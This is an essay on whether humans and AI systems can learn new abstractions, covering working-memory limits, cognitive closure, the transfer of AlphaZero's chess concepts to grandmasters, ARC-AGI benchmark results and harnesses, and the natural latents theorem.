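Zero may have come late because few people needed it, but that can't explain why probability did too. People have gambled for thousands of years, often for a lot of money. Suppose two players each stake 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, and have to stop with one leading by two rounds to one. How should they share the 64 coins? Luca Pacioli, a leading mathematician, proposed in 1494 to divide such stakes in proportion to the rounds each player had won, which would give the leader about 43. Blaise Pascal worked out the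 right answer in 1654, in letters to Pierre de Fermat. If the leader won the next round, he would take all 64 coins, and if he lost, the players would be level and he would be due 32. The two outcomes are equally likely, so he should get the average, 48.

Most adults can follow this in a couple of minutes, yet gamblers who had every reason to think about it missed it for centuries. Natural selection is similar. The biologist Thomas Huxley's reaction to the idea was "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!", but farmers had bred animals for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published it in 1858.

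These delays are compatible with general learning machinery and with the claim that people can eventually reach such abstractions, but not with the idea that attention is usually enough. Pacioli was attending to the right problem, and so was every careful breeder. They may have failed partly because they lacked earlier steps. Darwin and Wallace reached the same idea independently after both had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food, which suggests that the discovery had become much easier by then. But those earlier steps came from other people, so how soon someone can learn an abstraction depends heavily on what their society has already worked out. A person with an equally good brain who was born a thousand years earlier might never have learned it.

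## Are there abstractions that people cannot learn?

A gambler in ancient Rome could presumably have learned how to divide the stakes if Pascal had been there to explain it. Natural abstractions that nobody could learn, even with the best teacher and unlimited time, would be a much bigger problem for the thesis of reach. Working memory is an obvious candidate for such a limit, because people can think about only a few things at once.

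### How many variables can people consider together?

Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and freshness matters more to them in carrot cakes than in chocolate cakes. Psychologists say that freshness and flavour interact. If that difference between carrot and chocolate is bigger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. You can't understand this pattern by looking at each variable separately.

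In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students to complete descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. All the participants had experience with this kind of data. So that the harder problems didn't simply have more bars, the researchers compared, for example, one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used eight bars in total. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), one comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

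The limit seems to be much the same whatever people are thinking about. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things at a time, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four, and that the same measure of complexity applies to understanding sentences and to drawing logical conclusions. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The words are easy, but readers have to match three people to three verbs all at once. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

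People routinely get around this limit, often by chunking. Speed is distance divided by time, which relates three variables, but a driver can treat it as one quantity, the position of a needle on a dial. A physics student can use changes in speed to define acceleration, treat that as one quantity too, and multiply it by mass to get force. The student never has to think about more than four things at once. People can also split a task into steps, as they do when they count or add up long numbers on paper.

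These methods have drawbacks. Someone who thinks of speed as a needle on a dial has to go back to the formula to work out what happens if the distance doubles and the time halves. Chunks take practice to form, and planning the steps of a task may require seeing how everything fits together, so people often need a teacher to show them. Those who can't form chunks or plan the steps may fall back on a simpler version of the problem. Halford worried that people who coordinate firefighting might do this under pressure and make the wrong decision.

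Some problems also can't be fully separated into simpler parts. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played soccer in the park. You can store this as two simpler facts: who played which game, and where each game took place. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, you would wrongly conclude from the simpler facts that John might have done so too, so you have to keep track of the person, game and place together. Ruthenis, who thinks the world divides into simple steps, is in effect assuming that important abstractions rarely have parts that must be tracked together like this.

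However, even a problem with many interacting variables can have an easy procedure. For example, turning over any one of a hundred coins changes whether the number of heads is odd or even. But if you go through the coins one by one, you only have to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. The limit of about four variables therefore applies to what people can take in at once, and a concept they can use step by step may involve far more.

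Diagrams help by letting people see relationships they would otherwise have to work out. In the experiments in *Flexibility in data interpretation*, people detected patterns faster with graphs than with tables, and just as accurately, but graphs also seemed to make their interpretations less flexible. What people notice also depends partly on how the graph is drawn. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* notes that researchers have often seen people respond very differently to two graphs of the same information.

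Mathematicians have worked with five-dimensional spaces since the 19th century. They calculate distances as they do in three dimensions, but add up five squares instead of three. Most of the people who practised on four-dimensional mazes also learned to find their way around. Halford's conclusion that people would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world therefore goes too far, since his experiment tested how well people interpret unfamiliar graphs.

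### Problems and mysteries

Some thinkers expect human understanding to have limits that no notation could overcome. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, he says, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Humans are animals too, so some questions are probably as far beyond us as prime numbers are beyond rats. Chomsky thinks our abilities and limits have the same source, just as the genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings.

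This is a good reason to expect some limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Rats have no notation and nobody to teach them about primes, so we can't infer much about people from what rats fail to learn.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea a more exact form. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property, he proposed, if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness:

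1. Introspection makes us aware of consciousness, but tells us nothing about the brain.
2. Our senses show us the brain, but only as an object in space, and we can't see consciousness in it.
3. When scientists infer something they can't see, they introduce only what they need to explain the things they can see. Studying the brain in this way will therefore lead only to more physical concepts.

The third step looks weakest. Physicists have developed concepts, such as quantum amplitudes, that resemble nothing anyone has seen. McGinn could reply that amplitudes still explain physical observations, but scientists can also try to explain brain scans together with people's reports of their experiences.

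Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, objected that animals aren't baffled by what they can't understand, because they don't understand the question. People do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, which seems encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they can answer it. If there are questions we can't ask, we wouldn't notice them.

David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including any mind, so a supposedly superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with technology. He compares the belief that parts of the world are beyond human understanding to belief in the supernatural.

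But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With a rulebook and enough paper, you could do all the calculations of a chess program by hand and play brilliantly, perhaps taking thousands of years over each move, without knowing why any move was good. Deutsch could answer that you would understand if someone explained it, but universality doesn't guarantee an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

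### Are people general learners or specialists?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about much the same question. LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, quotes Hassabis as saying that brains are "in fact extremely general". He meant that they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

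LeCun supported his view with a calculation that extends the dax example. There are 2^n possible combinations of n yes-or-no inputs. A function gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions.

| Inputs | Combinations of inputs | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits |
| 52 | about 4.5 quadrillion | a number with about 1.4 quadrillion digits |

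LeCun treated the million or so fibres of the optic nerve as inputs, which gives 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, the same as the number of ways to sort the apple pictures. He assumed that a brain has 10^14 connections and that describing each one takes 32 bits. There can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, far too few to have one for each function. On these figures, there are too few brains even for all the functions of 52 inputs, because listing one function's answers to every possible input would take 4.5 × 10^15 bits, more than the 3.2 × 10^15 bits that describe a brain.

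The arithmetic is right, so nobody can learn every function, even with unlimited training. Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that people have finite time and attention, which Hassabis's "enough time, memory and data" leaves out. But the same calculation applies to any computer, or any other mind of finite size.

Also, almost none of the functions LeCun counts could be natural abstractions, which learners can arrive at from partial information. Nearly all of them are noise with no short description, like the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem. You would more or less have to memorise them, and nothing else in the world would give you a clue to the answers you hadn't seen.

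There may be abstractions that people cannot learn because their descriptions are too long. For example, the shortest description of some regularity in the world could be a billion bits long. The regularity would still be extremely simple compared with noise, and its description would fit easily on a phone, but no person could learn it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on noise. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because it is fairly easy to write a program that beats him. They think people are excellent at adapting, but only within the range of tasks they evolved for.

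That range would have to be surprisingly wide. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in vehicles they designed, though their ancestors had no experience of either. It concludes that generality comes in degrees, and that people have a lot of it without being universal. This seems right, and I think Hassabis and LeCun could both accept it without giving up much.

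Carlsen's losses don't prove that he lacks any concepts, either. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone, but people still understand multiplication. To find out whether a chess program has concepts that people lack, someone would have to extract its concepts and try to teach them to people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still recovered many human chess concepts from its neural network, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

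Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. When AlphaZero considers a position, its network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as another list, v, that gives a score to each position. To calculate the score, v·z, you multiply each number in v by the matching number in z and add up the results. They searched for concepts like this:

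1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in its training.
2. They compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with alternatives it had rejected, and looked for a v that scored the planned moves at least as highly at every step, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. Of all the lists that did this, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which tends to make most of them zero.
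3. They found other positions in which the same v favoured AlphaZero's plan, and used these as puzzles.
4. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. Before training, this student had to agree with AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. The selection removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. To check that a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept only the concepts for which AlphaZero's games worked better, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

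Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidate concepts remained after filtering. The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, who had all won a world championship title, and gave each three or four concepts to learn. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

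| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. At first, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

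This concept is an unfamiliar combination of ideas that grandmasters already know, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece. On the library view, new concepts form this way, which helps explain why a few examples could be enough. A beginner who knew only the rules of chess would presumably have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

The average gain is much less certain than it appears in the table. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two. With results this mixed, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3.

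The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was often an odd-looking move, and they might have improved as much by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong already look for unusual moves. They ran that comparison only with their AI student, which learned much less from random positions than from puzzles about a concept.

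The selection of concepts matters even more for the thesis of reach. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. But if AlphaZero has concepts that are very hard to teach, the teachability test would tend to remove them before any grandmaster saw them. The test may also have removed some concepts that people would find easy, because the student was another version of AlphaZero. So the experiment is decent evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, but it could not have shown that they can learn all of them.

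One of the surviving concepts may also have been too hard. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a grandmaster who didn't seem to learn when to put space ahead of winning back a pawn. The researchers suggest this concept might need more examples. They also found that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their old strategies more.

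### Strategies that people learn but rarely find

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that players now consider the move reasonable.

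Silver also describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing itself, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had developed over many centuries. It then dropped some of them for patterns of its own, which top players now study. Two very different learners therefore arrived at the same abstractions, though both were learning the same small, artificial world.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victories, and they also began to make more new moves. Some of this could be memorisation, since a player can copy a good move without understanding the concept behind it. Even so, the professionals clearly learned something from machines that they had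 not discovered by themselves.

A laboratory experiment illustrates the gap between learning and discovery. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had 1,155 people play a game in which they made ten moves through a network of positions, winning or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. The researchers organized the players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players, and each new generation could watch recordings of the previous one. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

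In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. In the groups that started with machines, human players learned it every time, and in nine of the 15 groups it survived to the last generation. In each generation after the first, about 30–50% of the players in these groups mentioned accepting losses when they described their strategy. Some of the others may have been imitating moves without understanding them.

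Most of the players must have known from ordinary life that it can be worth accepting small losses now for bigger gains later. They didn't think of using that idea here, much as students who knew the fortress story didn't think of applying it to the tumour. The machines had also trained on 1,000 networks before demonstrating anything, while people in the first generation had practised on only six. With more practice, more people might have found the strategy. The experiment shows how a machine can help people reach an abstraction they could easily have learned already, but it doesn't test whether they could learn a really difficult one.

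### Names for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest inventing words for machine concepts. They point out that chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" for positions that would otherwise take a long description, and they think people will need similar words to understand AlphaZero. New words would also help researchers remember that a machine's concept may differ from the human concept it resembles. For example, if part of a network responds to positive and negative reviews, calling it a "sentiment" detector might hide how it differs from the human idea of sentiment.

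Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words even if a long description can express anything a new word can, because long descriptions are hard to use as parts of other thoughts. If English had no word for "house", it would be much harder to come up with "houseboat". This fits what we know about working memory, since a word lets people treat a complicated idea as a single chunk.

But having a word for something is different from understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues accept. Children can recite "seven" long before they know what it means. If Carey is right, the word still helps because it serves as a placeholder until they work out the concept, and names for machine concepts could do the same for adults. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated adding new words to a language model's vocabulary, but they didn't test whether such words help people learn.

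Naming a concept may not help people learn it if the concept is too large. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is perhaps the best candidate for a system that uses such a concept. Brinkmann and colleagues class its discoveries as unlearnable because they haven't yet given people any new intuitions about how proteins fold. That seems premature, since AlphaFold is less than a decade old. Its success may also depend on a vast number of small regularities, in which case there might be no single abstraction that people have failed to learn.

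A convincing example of a natural abstraction that people can't learn would be one that very different AI systems all arrive at, but that experts still can't use after years of good teaching. Experiments that start with the easiest concepts to teach are unlikely to find one.

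## Do today's AI systems learn new abstractions as people do?

AlphaZero learned its chess concepts by playing millions of games against itself, so it did not learn them on demand. Language models can learn faster. If you describe the sport of fierljeppen to one, it can immediately answer questions about it without any change to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. But the model may have already read about fierljeppen, so a fair test needs rules it can't have seen before. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, has designed tests of this kind since 2019.

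Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, his first test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, for example, any connected group of fewer than three tiles of the same colour turns green. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

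### How well people do

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 40 people supervised by video call and to 220 people online. Each puzzle came with two to six examples, and people had three attempts. The supervised group solved 89.5% of the puzzles and the online group 80.1%. Scores in the online group ranged from 14% to 100%, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

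People got faster as they went along but slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were tired. This fits the library view of learning, since the researchers had picked puzzles whose rules overlapped as little as possible, leaving people little to reuse.

Many people also made the same mistakes. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people in the online group drew the right grid on their first try, but more drew one of the three most common wrong grids. Presumably the examples fitted more than one rule, and people's shared expectations led them to the wrong one. Those expectations must have helped on most puzzles, because the puzzle designers share them.

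ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the players what the buttons do, what the shapes are, or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Unlike the video game with the key and the door, these games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects, so players have to rely on core knowledge. The designers also checked for games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

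ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for 25 of the games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only six of twelve finished another, and two of fourteen finished the hardest. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one.

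Some of the people who failed might have succeeded if they had kept going. Unsuccessful attempts in ARC Prize's testing lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes, and anyone who was stuck could move on to another game and try to earn $5 there. Still, more than half of the attempts by these members of the public failed, even though the players paid attention, explored freely and got immediate feedback.

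### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't limit how long AI systems can think, but it counts every move they make. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, its score for the level is (h/a)², up to 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If an AI matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many moves on the second, and never finishes the third, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%.

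The comparison depends a lot on which human sets the baseline. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but switched to a typical player in April 2026 after finding that one unlucky early choice could make the baseline impossible to match. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now ranks everyone who completed the level by number of moves and uses the middle player, or whichever of the middle two took more moves.

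The baseline still leaves out everyone who got stuck. For this reason, and because squaring the ratio further lowers any score below the baseline, momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking". This is a fair complaint about the launch announcement, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which put human performance at 100% and AI at 0.26%. The human figure meant that people had finished every game, while the AI figure measured how few moves the AI needed.

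If people were scored the same way as the AI, the average human would get between 40% and 80%, according to momom2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores. But 48% is still far above the AI's 0.26%, so the gap between people and AI in March was real.

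### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose slowly until late 2024. In a post that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet says that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

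However, the grid puzzles are no longer a reliable test of learning, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train their models on them. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. Its training data evidently included plenty of ARC material. A model with that much training may recognise a rule that a person would have to work out.

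The games are harder to prepare for because ARC Prize deliberately made the private ones different from the public ones, but scores still rose. The table shows results with two kinds of harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and actions. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

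| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, so these systems aren't completing the games by trying every possible move.

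### What the harness keeps

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that the model kept losing what it had worked out. Sol reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after the move. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens, and some levels take people about 50 moves.

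OpenAI then ran the public games again, keeping Sol's reasoning and summarizing older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a better score, but its explanation is convincing, because a person who forgot every thought after every move would play badly too.

ARC Prize made a similar comparison when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. With notes alone, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored over 98% at both settings. Presumably it had needed the extra effort mainly to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

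The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, seems wrong, at least for this harness. The harness contains no hints about the games and only gives the model back its own output. Even with only notes, Astra scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human, and on harder games.

Other harnesses raise scores more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes one called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% without it. Sol had a second try, with more reasoning, at any game on which it scored below 80, and the better score counted. Schema gives the model a method for finding the rules of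 a game, but doesn't contain the rules themselves. In that way it resembles the hint in the tumour experiment.

Such help may not work on every game. An earlier harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The second game was also the hardest for people, and only two of fourteen finished it.

In all these cases, the model's parameters stay the same while it plays. Everything it has learned about a game is in the text and reasoning that the harness feeds back to it, and deleting those erases the learning. The parameters supply the more general ability to think of possible rules and test them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which this division is easy to see. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas,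 and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a freely available model on a single graphics card.

### Did Astra learn an abstraction?

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a sample from one game: "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" The note records the level (the eighth), which way a hub is facing, and the lengths of some moving parts.

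This meets the definition of an abstraction, because Astra reduced a screen of 4,096 cells to a few quantities that were enough to predict what would happen next. It did so on demand, within a single game and without anyone explaining anything. If it had chosen the quantities badly, it would have needed many more moves. Only four of the eleven people who tried this game finished it.

Astra combined concepts it already had, those of a hub, a direction and a length. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero also combined ideas they already knew, and so did the people who saved shapes as "helpers" in the puzzle experiment. If such combinations count as new concepts for people, they should count for Astra too.

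Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is. That worry is reasonable because the games, unlike snow or economies, are small, exact and free of noise, so a short list of rules can describe them perfectly. The people who designed the games also made sure that humans could solve them, and Astra learned from an enormous amount of human writing. So it isn't surprising that Astra describes the games in terms people can follow, and this is weak evidence that a mind with a different history would do the same.

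The models may also be handicapped by the format of the tests, which has little to do with concepts. People saw the games as pictures, while the official tests gave the models text, with a symbol for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well AI systems do on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize paper disagrees, because the Duke harness got high scores with the same kind of text. Both could be partly right, since a clever strategy can make up for poor perception.

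### Evidence from mathematics

According to Faisal, ARC Prize is planning a fourth version of the test for early 2027 to measure what it calls the "invention gap", or whether AI can create new ideas in addition to applying known ones. The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 may provide some of the best evidence on this question.

One of these disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is an old claim about when certain systems of equations can be run backwards, and the AI found a counterexample, a specific case in which the claim fails. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. So finding it required some good idea about where to look, but the result is stated entirely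 in familiar algebra.

A second result concerns how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. An Anthropic model proved that it can grow with a slightly lower power of the length. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof and strengthened the result. They could hardly have done this without understanding the ideas in the proof, so experts could learn whatever was new in it.

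It is harder to judge whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November, contains a new concept. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later, so new ideas can't account for most of the original length. The checks prove that the argument is right, but they don't show whether it introduces a new concept or uses old ones cleverly.

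Mathematicians had only about two weeks to study the proof before December. If it contains important new concepts, they will probably name them and use them on unrelated problems, as they did with groups and fields. Until then, the safest claim is that AI systems have found combinations of known concepts that no human had found. That is already a lot, since Darwin's idea could be described that way too.

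### Before and after the test

Both people and models bring prior knowledge to these tests. The people who played the games had never seen them before, but they had spent decades moving around among objects. The models had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps many practice puzzles. People also reason much better when they already have relevant knowledge, so the ARC Prize paper goes too far when it argues that human reasoning, unlike that of AI systems, isn't tied to knowledge.

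At least some of the puzzles seem to need less background knowledge than the largest models have. Faisal mentions a very small model, with 76 million parameters, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score from 2025, although the two scores are on different sets of puzzles.

The difference is larger after the test. People who finish a game usually remember something about it the next day, and might recall it months later when they see something similar. GPT-6 Astra starts its next game with the same parameters and, unless somebody has saved its notes, no record of the last one.

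This makes no difference to a single game, but much of human learning builds on what came before. A student who has learned algebra doesn't have to reread the textbook before every problem. A model with saved files can do something similar, but it has to find the right file and reread it each time, and the files take up space in its input.

Developers can make the learning permanent by training the model on records of its own attempts. Frieder did this for one of the submissions to each competition. But the model learned this way before the test began, and it used many recorded attempts where a person might have needed only one.

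## Should more advanced AI be expected to have the same capacity?

Today's best models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, even if they forget the rules when the game ends. Nobody can test whether future systems will be able to learn every concept that people can. The main reason to expect that they will is that they will have to predict the same world. If a gear's speed of rotation is the one useful summary of how its atoms move, a machine that predicts gears well should learn that concept too.

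### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently. Each explanation uses a "latent", a quantity that an agent infers but doesn't observe directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

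1. Once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). This is mediation.
2. You can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). This is redundancy.

The gear's rotation roughly meets both conditions. You can measure it from any patch, and once you know it, the jitter in one patch doesn't help you predict the jitter in a distant one. By contrast, parents' genes help explain why two brothers are similar in height, but you can't work out those genes from one brother's height.

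According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent meets the first condition, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, or it wouldn't fully explain the connection between them. This includes Alice's latent, because she can get it from either one. For example, Bob might count the teeth that pass a pointer. If the gear has 20 teeth and he counts 40 a second, it is turning twice a second.

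Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of X₁ as his latent, which trivially meets the first condition. For the guarantee to hold, he must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone. He could also have used X₂, so he must be able to work out her latent from X₂ alone too, which is the second condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the same side will nearly always come up more often in both batches. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in a batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

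The theorem makes the strong assumptions that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show that the concepts people care about are among them. It also guarantees only that Bob's model contains the necessary information, and he may never use it. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain how the parts are connected, but they argue this only informally.

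### Two ways to summarise an orbit

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data about gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's law from the orbits, it should have predicted other forces correctly. Instead, its predictions implied nonsensical laws, which differed from one dataset to another.

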